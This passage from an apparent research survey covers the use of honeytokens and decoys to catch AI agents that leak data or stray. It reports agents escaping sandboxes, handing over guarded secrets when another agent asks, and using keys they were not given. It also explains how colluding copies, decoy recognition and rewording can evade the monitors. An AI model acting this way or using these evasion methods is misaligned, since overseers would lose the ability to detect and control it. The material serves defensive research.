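Many agents may also be copies of one model, and copies given similar instructions will often choose alike. If ten copies leak on the same day, and the defender plants decoys independently at the equilibrium rate of 25%, with each decoy having an 80% chance of exposing the leak, the chance of at least one alarm is 89%, compared with 20% for a single copy. But copies also share their skill at recognising decoys. If one can spot the firm's fake codes, the rest probably can too, and the defender loses all ten chances of an alarm.

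The sender and the recipient may act as a single player, for example if both run on the same model or serve the same dishonest principal. They can then agree on an encoding that text matching won't detect, and the recipient can avoid using anything that looks like a decoy. Alarms triggered by the use of a decoy work best when the recipient is greedier or less well informed than the sender. A model of collusion between the two needs to treat them as one player that chooses what to send, how to disguise it and whether to use it.

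The leaker's loss from detection, f, is still the hardest quantity to interpret, since shutdown may mean nothing to an AI agent. Modellers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the agent's behaviour. In the planting game, the leaker stops leaking when the announced planting rate exceeds g/(d(g + f)), where g is its gain from an undetected leak and d is the chance that a decoy exposes a leak. If an agent stops at 25% and d is 0.8, then f must be four times g. The defender can use this ratio to set the planting rate without knowing what either number means to the agent. The firm can run the same agent thousands of times at different announced rates, which nobody can do with a human spy. The estimate may still be wrong if the agent recognises the test or if its next task offers a larger gain.

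Collins and colleagues recommend that modellers consider several possible sets of players, actions and payoffs, and let the defender learn which is correct from imperfect signals. They also suggest basing payoffs on real measurements and checking how much errors in them matter. Pawlick and colleagues offer some reassurance on this last point, finding that in the honeypot game with evidence the defender almost always does better when the attacker departs from its best strategy. An agent that reasons badly therefore usually does less harm than the model predicts.

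The firm can also test whether a game is the right model. If an agent leaks just as often when the announced planting rate rises from 0 to 100%, decoys do not deter that agent, and the firm should choose the decoys' number and placement for detection alone.

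## Experiments that follow planted data from agent to agent

To apply these games, a defender needs some idea of how often agents pass information on and how often a search detects this. Several research groups have measured both by giving one AI agent invented data and looking for it in what other agents receive. Most of them wanted to measure leaks rather than catch a leaker, but their method is almost the same as planting a honeytoken and searching for it.

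### How much reaches other agents

Each scenario in *AgentLeak* contains an office task and invented private data, such as account numbers and diagnoses. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran all 1,000 scenarios on five models between October 2025 and January 2026. The models were Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4o, all far behind today's best. After excluding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote, sent and stored. Each trace covers two attempts at the same task, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent.

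The pairs leaked data in 27.2% of their final answers, compared with 43.2% for the single agents. But their messages to each other contained leaks in 68.8% of traces, and their shared memory did in 46.7%. Every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or in the final answer.

| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages leaked | Clean answer, but a leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
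| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

An inspector who read only the final answers would have missed the leaks in the last column, which occurred in 62.4% of healthcare traces. A clean answer is poor evidence that the messages between agents were also clean. GPT-4o, for example, kept most secrets from users but passed them freely to its partner agent.

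Attacks made almost no difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an adversary, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so most of this leakage was probably careless oversharing. In a smaller test of four popular toolkits for building agent systems, also without attacks, messages leaked only 28% to 35% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's rate was 69.3% even without attacks. Something else in the set-up must explain the gap, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a firm's own agents.

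El Yagoubi and colleagues also checked two other channels, tool calls and logs, in 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent private fields to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios and leaked them in their logs even more often. A search that covers only messages would miss a honeytoken that an agent put straight into a tool call.

### Whether sharing inside one system is a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues count the 68.8% as leaks even if nobody outside the organisation sees the messages between the coordinator and its partner, because sharing the data within the organisation already breaks the rule of data minimisation. They distinguish this policy breach from the extra risk it creates, and both from an actual breach, in which the data reaches somebody unauthorised. The benchmark measures only policy breaches. They accept that an organisation that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs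 may decide to tolerate these.

This defence of the measurement is fair, but it means that 68.8% is only the rate at which agents shared too much. An unknown and probably much smaller share of those messages would have done any harm.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the objection by studying agents that serve different people. Its benchmark has 265 scenarios in which a team shares one AI system, for example to plan a patient's discharge from hospital or to assign work to engineers. Each piece of information has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may see it. The personnel department might be allowed to know about an employee's medical appointment, for instance, but not a colleague who only wants to arrange a meeting.

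The tests included recent models, all instructed to put privacy first. When each person's agent could message the others directly, Claude Fable 5.1 exposed 10.2% of the restricted items to someone who should not have had them, GPT-6 Astra 13.1% and Kimi K2.5 33.6%. These rates are not comparable with those from *AgentLeak*, because *AgentLeak* counts traces with at least one leak, while *PiSAs* counts individual items and treats an item as leaked if it got out in any of three runs. They do show that agents running on models newer than those of 2024 still share information with each other without authorisation.

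Giving agents both private and shared memory reduced the share of unsuitable items in messages from 9.9% to 6.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol under the strictest privacy instruction, partly because the agents looked things up instead of asking. But the share of restricted items that reached the wrong person rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0% across the different privacy instructions. A security team that searched only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy.

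Human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of the labels for who may see an item, which leaves a lot of disagreement relative to a leak rate of around 10%. Honeytokens avoid this disagreement because no task needs them. The scenarios are also simpler than office work. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which compares privacy benchmarks, describes a version of *PiSAs* with 85 scenarios as scripted and without tool calls.

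### Which items travel

Gupta and colleagues also compared three kinds of information that a task did not need. They tested a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent that gathered facts for a decision, and counted how often each kind ended up in its notes:

- Personal details with no connection to the task appeared 0.2% of the time.
- Private details attached to a fact that the task did need appeared 35.7% of the time.
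- Facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision appeared 42.9% of the time.

Systems of several agents showed the same order at generally lower rates. This is probably the study's most useful result for honeytokens. A decoy unrelated to an agent's work is like the personal details, and might stay in the notes for years while real secrets leak. The made-up insurance reference inside a patient's record is a better decoy because it is attached to something the recipient wants. However, the study did not include random codes, and an agent may treat a meaningless string differently from a colleague's reason for missing a meeting.

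Whether a planted item leaks can depend as much on what another agent asks for as on the item itself. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, one agent holds a randomly generated secret, such as a deployment key, and has orders never to share it. A second agent needs the secret and asks for it for up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-32B gave the secret away in 66 of the 152 episodes used for development, and gpt-oss-20b in 146 of 238. The secret never leaked in control episodes where the other agent asked only about ordinary details of the task (53 with Qwen3-32B and 58 with gpt-oss-20b), or in 25 episodes where Qwen3-32B worked alone.

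The controls make this unusually clean evidence that one agent's request caused another agent to leak. They also show that a month without leaks is weak evidence that an agent will keep a secret when asked for it. The firm's finance agent might never mention its discount code during ordinary work and still reveal it the first time the purchasing agent asks. gpt-oss-20b refused when the other agent named the secret, so in that model's tests the other agent instead asked for a whole block of configuration text that contained it. The model's high leak rate further supports putting decoys inside material that agents copy whole.

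### How far an item gets

The links between agents affect how far information spreads. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document of invented personal data and told another to gather information, supposedly for their shared task. The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds. The researchers then counted the private items in the second agent's final message, first by exact match and then by asking a model whether a reader could infer the rest.

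The experiments used networks of four to six agents in six different shapes. In a star, a central agent relays everything, and the star with a ring also links the outer agents to their neighbours. The table gives the share of private items recovered with six agents.

| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
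| Star with a ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

Dense networks leaked more than sparse ones with Llama and DeepSeek. With GPT-4o, the differences between networks were mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Distance between agents explains much of the pattern. In a chain of six Llama agents with the private document at one end, the next agent recovered 21.8% of the items, and the agents after it recovered 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%, so the leak roughly halved with each extra step. Most of the leakage happened in the first three or four rounds.

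Leak rates also varied by type of data. Dates, times and places leaked most, names rarely, and social security and card numbers almost never. A fake card number, one of Spitzner's examples of a honeytoken, may therefore be a poor choice for catching agents that have learned to guard card numbers. Places and dates can cause false alarms because they may appear in a message by chance. This could happen with the country "Guernsey", one of the private items, but not with the reference number "UID-PRWBO4TB" in the same document.

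Copies of leaked secrets can increase as information passes along a chain of agents. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a line of four small models that planned a software task, looked up information, wrote code and carried out the work. Each agent added its output to a common record that all later agents read. The researchers planted 40 fake secrets, such as access keys, in the files and searched for exact matches. In the traffic they analysed in detail, 34 of 78 messages between agents contained at least one secret. The third agent received 169 copies of secrets and the fourth received 289.

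Suppose later agent j repeats a secret with probability pⱼ if none before it has done so. The chance that at least one of them repeats it is

1 − ∏ (1 − pⱼ)

In a network where agents forward only their own replies, a secret travels down the chain only if each agent repeats it. In a common record the secret stays in place, and each new reader may leak it. If three later agents each have an independent 20% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A firm with a chain of agents should therefore search for the planted code close to where it was planted. A firm with a common record can also catch the code later, though by then many copies may exist.

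Across 2,000 tasks, 71.2% of the final outputs contained a secret when no defence was running. The rate was 70.4% for the least hostile requests and 73.5% for explicit attempts to extract credentials, so ordinary collaboration was enough to cause leaks, as in *AgentLeak*.

### Following one string through four stages

These experiments mostly count how much arrives. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, recorded where each planted string stopped. The strings consist of the word SECRET and eight random characters, and a logger looks for them in every tool call. It records four stages:

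1. **Exposed:** a tool returns text containing the string to an agent.
2. **Persisted:** the agent writes the string into shared memory.
3. **Relayed:** another agent reads it there.
4. **Executed:** the string appears in an outgoing action, such as an email.

Wang put the strings in malicious instructions rather than using them to mark confidential data. The instructions were hidden in web pages, stored notes and other material, and told the agent to send a report to an attacker's address. Of the main experiment's 764 runs, 508 contained an attack and 256 were clean controls.

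In the relay scenario, one agent summarises a web page into shared memory, and another reads the summary and emails a report. The planted string reached the emailed report in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini, all eight with DeepSeek Chat v3, and three of 20 with GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the malicious page in all 40 of their runs but never copied the string into memory, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Checking only the outgoing emails would have given the same percentages but would not have shown that the first agent's summary determined the outcome.

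The same logging method can be used for honeytokens. The firm could record when the finance agent opens the notes containing K7Q2-88VD, when the code enters shared memory, when the purchasing agent reads it and when it leaves in a message. These records would answer some of the questions about the code's route that remained after it was found in the outgoing log.

The rates do not carry over to other kinds of planted data, because a model may drop a string when it detects that the surrounding instruction is an attack, yet copy a harmless-looking discount code. In the Claude runs, the summaries accurately passed the page's legitimate content to the other agent but left out the string. If that content had been confidential, a search for the string would have missed the leak.

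A text match can also produce a false positive if an agent quotes the string while refusing to act on it or warning a colleague. Wang checked 22 successful attacks by hand and found no such case, although the results table lists 49 successful attacks. The firm's team would face the same ambiguity if the support agent wrote to a manager, "There is a strange code in the finance notes."

A pilot with 186 more runs used PDF files and pairs of different models. In all three runs with GPT-4o-mini in both roles and the instruction in visible text, the string reached the second agent, but that agent never sent it on. Searching the memory for the string would have detected all three cases, while an alarm triggered only by use of the string would have missed them. When Claude Haiku read memory that GPT-4o-mini had written, it sent the string out in two of three runs, so a model that writes clean summaries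 may still act on what another agent has stored. These results are preliminary because there were only three runs of each kind.

### What each kind of search misses

The *AgentLeak* scenarios contain three kinds of planted data: unique marker strings, fakes in a valid format such as card numbers that pass the usual checksum, and plain statements. The benchmark uses text matching to look for the markers, field extraction to look for anything with the format of a regulated number, and a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to judge whether a passage reveals a private fact in other words. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,000 labelled passages.

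| Search | Leaks found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | 8.0% | 0% |
| Text match and field extraction | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The false-alarm rates are slightly puzzling, because adding searches to the judge should not make false alarms rarer, and elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 4.8% for the judge alone.

In the first row, only 8% of the leaks contained a marker, and text matching found those. The other 92% had no marker to find, so they don't count toward the miss rate β, which is close to zero for markers copied exactly.

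In a breakdown of 226 detected leaks, the text match accounted for 18, field extraction for 24 and the judge for the remaining 184. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models have learned to suppress obvious markers. If so, honeytokens should look like ordinary business data. But the text match may also have found few leaks because the markers were a small part of what the agents read, and the breakdown does not show which explanation is right. It also covers only 226 cases, while more than 3,400 traces leaked.

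Field extraction helps when the defender does not know the exact secret, but only if the secret has a recognisable format. It would find a social security number but miss "they will pay up to €100". It also mistakes lookalikes for secrets, such as the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321, which contains something very like a social security number.

Tapwal and colleagues show how much harder it is to detect leaks without the exact string. They compared their system, PRISM, with existing scanners, trained classifiers and a model judge. The last column below shows the reduction in leaking tasks as a share of the 71.2% that leaked without a defence.

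| Detector | Tasks still leaking | Share of leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (finds personal data) | 65.8% | 8% |
| TruffleHog (finds keys and passwords) | 64.2% | 10% |
| Model judge | 63.1% | 11% |
| detect-secrets (finds keys and passwords) | 43.3% | 39% |
| Decision-tree classifier | 19.2% | 73% |
| Classifier that labels each word | 15.0% | 79% |
| PRISM | 0% | 100% |

PRISM detects leaks while the model is writing. A model that is copying a random key has very little uncertainty about each next token, so PRISM checks for a sudden drop in uncertainty and for text formatted like a credential. It combines 16 such signals into a risk score, masks a token when the score passes 0.30 and stops the output at 0.60. The full version needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply.

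The paper reports a precision of 1.000, so every alarm was correct, and a recall of 0.712, which should mean that PRISM caught 71.2% of leaks. That seems to contradict the leak rate of zero in the table. Tapwal and colleagues explain that recall counts individual suspicious passages, while the leak rate counts complete secrets in final outputs. But for eight of the nine defences tested, the reported recall equals the fall in the leak rate in percentage points. This suggests a simpler explanation, that recall was calculated by dividing the number of leaks stopped by all 2,000 tasks, including the 576 that had no leak to stop.

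Other figures are harder to explain. PRISM supposedly left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, although 71.2% of them would have contained a secret. Its precision was 0.864 on a separate set of 200 tasks. The model judge and a simple rule-based filter have the same results in every column, which may be an error. The ranking is more believable than the exact scores.

PRISM's risk score does not rely on a list of the 40 secrets. As a fallback, PRISM compares finished outputs with hashes of short fragments of each secret, but in this test the fallback caught nothing that the score had missed. A search for the 40 exact strings would have found every leak, because the researchers used that same search to decide what had leaked. Being searchable by its exact string is the main advantage of a honeytoken over a real secret that nobody has registered.

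*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* defines a leak in the same way. If σ is the secret string and oₜ is what the agent writes in its t-th call to the model, the first leak occurs at

τ = min { t : oₜ contains σ }

Searching for the secret showed the researchers exactly which call leaked it, without a judge. Their definition of a leak excludes the agent's private reasoning, where it may mention the secret without telling anyone, but does not consider where the secret goes. In two episodes, the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file where it belonged, which its orders allowed, and the search still counted a leak. A honeytoken search needs a list of places where the token may appear, or it will also report a leak when the token is written to its own storage.

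The study did not test reworded secrets. Information can also travel in an altered form that a text match does not see.

Model judges can catch some leaks that a text match misses, but their errors are harder to predict. The judge in *AgentLeak* missed 7.4% of leaks and tended to overlook medical facts described without a diagnosis. Gupta and colleagues used two judges together, which agreed with a majority of human reviewers on 88.7% of decisions. They had to use different rules for different channels. An item counted as present in an agent's notes only if both judges found it, but in a message if either did.

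Such error rates are tolerable in a benchmark where leaks are common. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 leaks, a search that finds 93.4% of leaks with a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would catch 93 real leaks and raise about 48,000 false alarms, or about one real leak in every 500 alarms. A text match for random codes would almost never raise an alarm by chance, but it would catch only the leaks that carried a code. The firm could run the text match all the time and use the judge only on the messages around an alarm, where leaks are far more likely and the team most needs to know what else got out.

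## Experiments on whether AI agents touch decoys

An agent is sure to read planted data that it receives as part of its task, but a decoy somewhere its task doesn't require it to go works only if the agent goes there anyway. The experiments on this question involve agents that stray outside their task or attack a system, not agents that leak information to one another. They still help in deciding where to put a decoy so that an agent will come across it.

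### How a request hook works

Before each step, an agent's harness sends the model a request containing everything in the context window. A request hook checks this text before the model receives it. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic released in August 2026 for companies that use its Claude models. A server that the customer controls inspects every prompt and tool result and returns "allow" or "deny", and the model does not start until the response arrives.

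In *Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, published in December 2026, Anthropic turns this hook into a detection point:

1. The company plants random strings in places where its agents should not go, and registers the strings with the hook.
2. An agent opens one of these places, and its tool returns text that includes a string.
3. The harness puts that text into the next request.
4. The hook finds the string and returns an error instead of passing the request to the model.

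Because the model never reads the string, it cannot judge whether the string looks fake, whereas the attacker in the signalling games always saw the item before deciding what to do. An agent could still avoid opening a file because its name looks suspicious. The hook also acts only after the tool has run, so the block comes too late if the command that opened the file also sent something out.

Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters. The firm's discount code, K7Q2-88VD, just meets that minimum. The strings should also be short, because tools often cut off long output and might split a long token. Searching for them takes little computing power. Anthropic's open-source program can scan hundreds of megabytes of requests per second on each processor core.

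The hook lets anyone who learns a token block requests from the company's agents by slipping the token into text they will read. A supplier could use this to stall the company's purchasing agent in the middle of a negotiation. Each company's tokens affect only its own traffic, and it can restore service by replacing the exposed token.

### When a subagent hits a token

Suppose the purchasing agent creates a subagent to compare offers, and the subagent opens a forbidden directory that contains a token. The hook blocks the subagent's next request. By default, Anthropic's program includes the token in the error message. If the purchasing agent quotes that message in its next request, the hook finds the token again and blocks the purchasing agent too. If its next request doesn't contain the token, the purchasing agent continues. Without the token in the error message, the purchasing agent might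 see only that its subagent had failed and try to work around the error.

This part of the study is the closest to leaks between agents. The hook works the same way whether a string came from a file or from another agent, so it could also stop a honeytoken that one agent had leaked to another when the recipient's harness passes the message to the model.

But the firm could not simply register K7Q2-88VD. The finance agent has to read its own notes, and a string registered for all of the firm's traffic would stop it the first time it did. To catch a leak, the hook has to identify which agent made the request and check whether that agent may hold the token. Constantin mentions exclusions by role, which might be enough if the firm could give each agent its own role.

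### The replay of 1,753 sessions

Anthropic tested the method on recorded sessions from Siren, an evaluation of how readily agents leave their sandbox. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). It has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 environments. Each weakened sandbox sat inside a second, hardened one with no internet access, and a tripwire between the two sandboxes recorded any escape. Anthropic replayed the sessions to see how often a honeytoken would have appeared in what the model was about to read.

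Of the 1,753 sessions, 1,294 had a recorded escape. A honeytoken would have stopped a request in 1,209 (93%) of those.

That is a high rate for such a simple search, but it depends on placing the tokens well. The researchers had built a weakness into each environment, so they had a fair idea of where an agent would come out. A company wouldn't have that advantage, because it would fix any weakness it knew that well. The number of sessions also makes the result look more reliable than it is. If the escapes were spread evenly, each of the 26 environments had about 50 of them, so one or two badly placed tokens could account for all 85 misses. A company with a different layout could do much worse.

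The 74% share of sessions with an escape is probably not typical either. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, even in these tempting scenarios, so the replay probably used models or settings that were more prone to escape. They also report that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate by up to 96%, which would leave honeytokens to detect only the remaining escapes.

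A replay cannot show what an agent would do after a block, because the recorded session continues as if nothing had been blocked. A live agent might give up, tell its user about the error or try another way to reach the same goal. How much harm a block prevents depends on how often agents do each of these, and measuring that would require running the sessions again with the hook switched on.

For detecting leaks between agents, the main limitation is that the tokens lay in places agents should not visit, and none were in messages. Anthropic suggests directories outside the sandbox, stores of secret keys, the names of servers where agents should never run, and network services outside an agent's assignment. An agent can tell a supplier the most its firm will pay without touching any of these, because it reads notes it is allowed to read and sends the message through a channel it is allowed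 to use.

### Decoys beside a real key and in its place

A straying agent can also miss a decoy because it finds what it needs elsewhere. *Optional Traps*, a set of small experiments from November 2026, began with a mock web service that held invented records. An AI agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model had the goal of exporting the records, which required a key. A debugging page leaked the real key. The decoys nearby were a backup file containing a fake key and an outdated part of the service that led nowhere.

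In about a minute, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests, without opening a decoy. It did the same in a second session, where one of the decoys generated endless pages of results to keep an intruder busy. Both sessions started from the same random seed and used exactly 8,030 tokens, so they are probably closer to one observation than to two. Even one example proves that an agent can leave every decoy unopened, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

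The experimenter then redesigned the service, replacing the leak with the bait. A smaller model (4 billion parameters) attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. Any client that used the decoy key lost access for 15 minutes.

| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with agent cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Does not exist | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
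| Shows a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the agent read the decoy key and was not cut off, it submitted a credential that the service did not recognise, possibly a bad copy of the decoy. With only 20 sessions, the true rate at which agents use the decoy key could be from about 76% to 99%. The instructions also told the agent which pages to look at, so the experiment shows that the agent would use a key it was led to, but not that it would find the key by itself.

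The middle row is the most valuable part of the design because it shows that removing the leak prevented all 20 exports just as well as the decoy did. Many tests of decoys compare a defended system only with an undefended one, and in that comparison the decoy would have seemed responsible for preventing the exports. The decoy's contribution was to identify the attacker and cut it off, which removing the page cannot do.

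The same reasoning partly applies inside the firm. If the purchasing agent has no use for the finance notes, denying it access protects them better than any number of honeytokens. But the finance and purchasing agents need a channel between them for their work, so the firm cannot close it, which makes detection more useful there.

A further test, on a rented cloud server, measured how quickly an alarm could lead to a response. An attacker with a valid key tried to log in to a decoy service, and the main service was refusing its requests within 303 milliseconds. All 100 requests from a legitimate program on the same network succeeded. This was a single scripted run, but it suggests that the response can be fast enough to be useful against an agent.

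### An honest agent that took the bait

In the last experiments in *Optional Traps*, teams of agents attacked the service while one honest agent tried to work there. Each agent had its own identity, so the service could cut off one without affecting the rest. In one run, three of the five attackers used the decoy key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service had shown it to them, while the other two kept their access. No attacker exported any records, but the decoy did little to prevent this because all five had been trying an address that did not exist.

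In another run, the honest agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. The honest agent in the first run saw the same kind of bait and left it alone. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they count against the assumption behind honeytokens that nobody honest will use one. A human employee with a working password seldom tries a stranger's, whereas an AI agent with a working key may try another simply because it looks more promising.

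A longer string does not prevent this kind of false alarm, just as it does not prevent those caused by innocent copies in backups and test scripts. How often this kind occurs depends on how tempting the decoy looks. *Optional Traps* recommends treating use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence and responding with a narrow, reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block.

### How often agents report a decoy

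An agent that recognises a decoy can avoid it. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) tested how often this happens with honeypots. AI models imitated 16 web applications by writing a reply to each request, and four AI agents tried to break in. Two of the agents were built on a simple harness, and the other two were the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The agents were told that they might be facing a honeypot and that they could report it and leave.

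The agents reported the imitations as honeypots in 24% of runs on average. They recognised decoys that followed simple fixed rules far more often, and sent them fewer requests, an average of 30.7 compared with 78.5 for the imitations. A capable model did not make a noticeably better imitation than a small one.

Such figures mean little without a false-positive rate, so Vero and colleagues also tested the agents on real applications. Gemini CLI was the agent most likely to report a honeypot, but it called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate. Its reports therefore reflected general suspicion more than an ability to recognise honeypots, much like those of an attacker in the signalling game whose detector gives many false warnings.

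Extra cleverness made the decoys easier to spot. The table gives the averages over all agents and all the imitating models.

| Instruction to the imitating model | Reported as a honeypot | Requests before the agent left |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 24% | 78.5 |
| Also persuade the attacker that the application is secure | 45% | 101.9 |
| Also try to plant instructions in an attacking agent | 50% | 49.1 |

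When agents explained their suspicions, they often cited replies that contradicted earlier ones or did not fit the application's published description. They also cited slow replies, but the slower imitations were not clearly easier to detect overall. Reusing stored replies from earlier sessions raised Gemini CLI's detection rate from 38% to 59% with one model, perhaps because the old replies did not fit the new conversation.

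A honeytoken is easier to hide than a honeypot because it doesn't have to respond to queries, but it must be consistent with the data around it. For example, a fake customer whose last order predates the firm's founding contradicts the other records, though an agent can notice this only if it reads enough of them.

Telling agents to watch for honeypots did little to reduce their success rates. With the warning, Claude Code broke into 98.8% of the deliberately vulnerable real applications, up from 92.5% without it, while Gemini CLI broke into 88.8%, down from 91.2%. Neither difference is large, and of the other two agents, one also did better with the warning and one did worse. A dishonest principal could therefore probably warn its agent about decoys without making it much worse at its job. The 24% rate is for agents that had been warned, and unwarned agents may well report fewer.

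### Tokens made for language models

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques, including decoys, for misleading, detecting or stopping AI agents that attack computer networks. The paper reports a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines built for hacking contests. That rate is for the defences as a whole, including traps that send an agent around in circles, so it isn't a detection rate for honeytokens.

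Ayzenshteyn and colleagues made honeytokens with special Unicode characters. They found that people and language models read or copy some of these characters differently. The Cyrillic letter а, for instance, looks like the Latin a but has a different Unicode number. A person and a model can therefore take the same password from a file and enter different strings. The string entered is a clue to whether a person or a model used the password.

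This adds nothing inside the firm, where every suspect is a language model. It could help after a use alarm at the supplier's end. If somebody there enters the firm's decoy discount code in the web shop, the characters might show whether it was the supplier's agent or an employee who had read the agent's messages. However, text matching would become less reliable. An exact search would miss a token if a model altered its characters while copying it, so the token register would have to list each version that might come back.

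Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also argue that language models are easy to lure. They say agents treat everything they read as valid, where a human might question inconsistencies, and favour weaknesses that look like textbook examples. The results from *Honeyval* a year later suggest that agents no longer trust what they read so generally, since contradictions were among the main reasons its agents gave for suspecting a decoy, although those agents had been warned. The honest agent that swapped its own key for a decoy shows that some models still trust what they find.

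### Placement on the path

Much of the difference between these results comes from how agents search. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed that the models they studied tend to exhaust one lead before trying another. If the first lead works, as the leaked key did in the first experiment of *Optional Traps*, the agent has no reason to look at anything else.

Agents that search widely touch decoys even when the decoys are not on the way to their goal. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports on 59 runs of a program that directs a team of attacking AI agents in a copy of a company's cloud account. The agents touched a decoy in every run. The median time to the first touch ranged from 1.5 minutes with GPT-5.6 Cyber to 12.5 minutes with GPT-6 Astra. Tracebit sells decoys. Its agents also started with few permissions and had to explore. They reached a goal in only 11 of the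 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without decoys, but several of the decoys were meant to mislead the agents as well as detect them.

| Test | Position of the decoy | How often the agent touched it |
|---|---|---|
| *Optional Traps*, first design | Beside a leaked real key | 0 of 2 sessions |
| *Optional Traps*, second design | In place of the leaked key | 19 of 20 sessions |
| Anthropic's replay | In forbidden places near a known weakness | 1,209 of 1,294 escapes |
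| Tracebit | Around a cloud account that agents had to explore | 59 of 59 runs |

The rates are not directly comparable because the experiments counted different events. The second design in *Optional Traps* counted only use of the decoy key, the replay counted any appearance of the token in text on its way to the model, and Tracebit counted any contact with a decoy. But the difference between the first two rows is too large for definitions to explain, even with so few sessions. Agents touch decoys that lie on their path, but whether they touch optional ones depends on their curiosity.

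*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places fake tools and fake credentials among the tools an agent can call, to detect agents that have obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions. The agent sees the fake tools whenever it reads its tool list, so it doesn't have to explore to find one.

Information leaks between agents through shared memory and messages. An agent that wants the firm's price limit and knows where to find it has no need to open a separate decoy file in shared memory, such as an invented list of passwords. If the note containing the price limit also contains a code, any agent that copies the whole note copies the code too.

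Anthropic's tokens were placed where no agent should go, so any contact with them could raise an alarm. Honest agents routinely read shared memory, so an alarm for a code stored there must wait until the code appears in a message to an agent that should not have it.

Messages have an advantage over files because the harness puts each one into the recipient's context, whether or not the recipient looks for it. A hook on the recipient's requests will therefore detect any code that arrives intact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related use of a token in a message channel. Employees were discussing a malicious prompt in Slack, a workplace chat service, when someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. They added a canary string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

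The token's appearance also matters. A fake key that seems to open something useful is good bait for a thief, but in shared memory honest agents can see it too, and one may try it to finish a task. A reference number that opens nothing gives an honest agent no reason to do anything except copy it along with the text. However, it can't trigger an alarm by being used, so the firm has to be able to search the place where it ends up.

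## What decoys have caught outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls who finds a decoy or knows how many leaks it missed. Most published cases also involve thieves, political parties or web scrapers, not AI agents leaking to one another.

### Stolen keys, tried within ten seconds

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a small group of honeypots that served fake configuration files containing decoy keys to Amazon's cloud. Over six days, from 29 August to 3 September 2026, a thief using six Google Cloud machines took 53 sets of keys according to the post's summary, or 52 according to its main text.

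The honeypots gave these keys to anyone who asked, so nobody had leaked them. The use alarm showed what the thief did next. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds later it made 19 calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, requesting the cheapest model in its family. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels tried a key on the same model, also ten seconds after taking it. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief was testing keys for resale, seeking free use of a model, or finding out what else the keys would open.

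The alarm connected each theft to a use in four steps:

1. A visitor requests the configuration file. The system apparently creates a new key at that moment, since the post counts the ten seconds from the key's creation.
2. The honeypot records the visitor's address and everything else it requests.
3. The visitor tries the key. Amazon recognises it but refuses the call, because the key's permissions deny everything.
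4. Tracebit, which supplied the keys, sends an alert with the time, the caller's address and the attempted action.

A key that appears in both records was taken from the honeypot and later tried at Amazon. The decoys also looked real under one simple test, because requests asking Amazon who owned a key succeeded.

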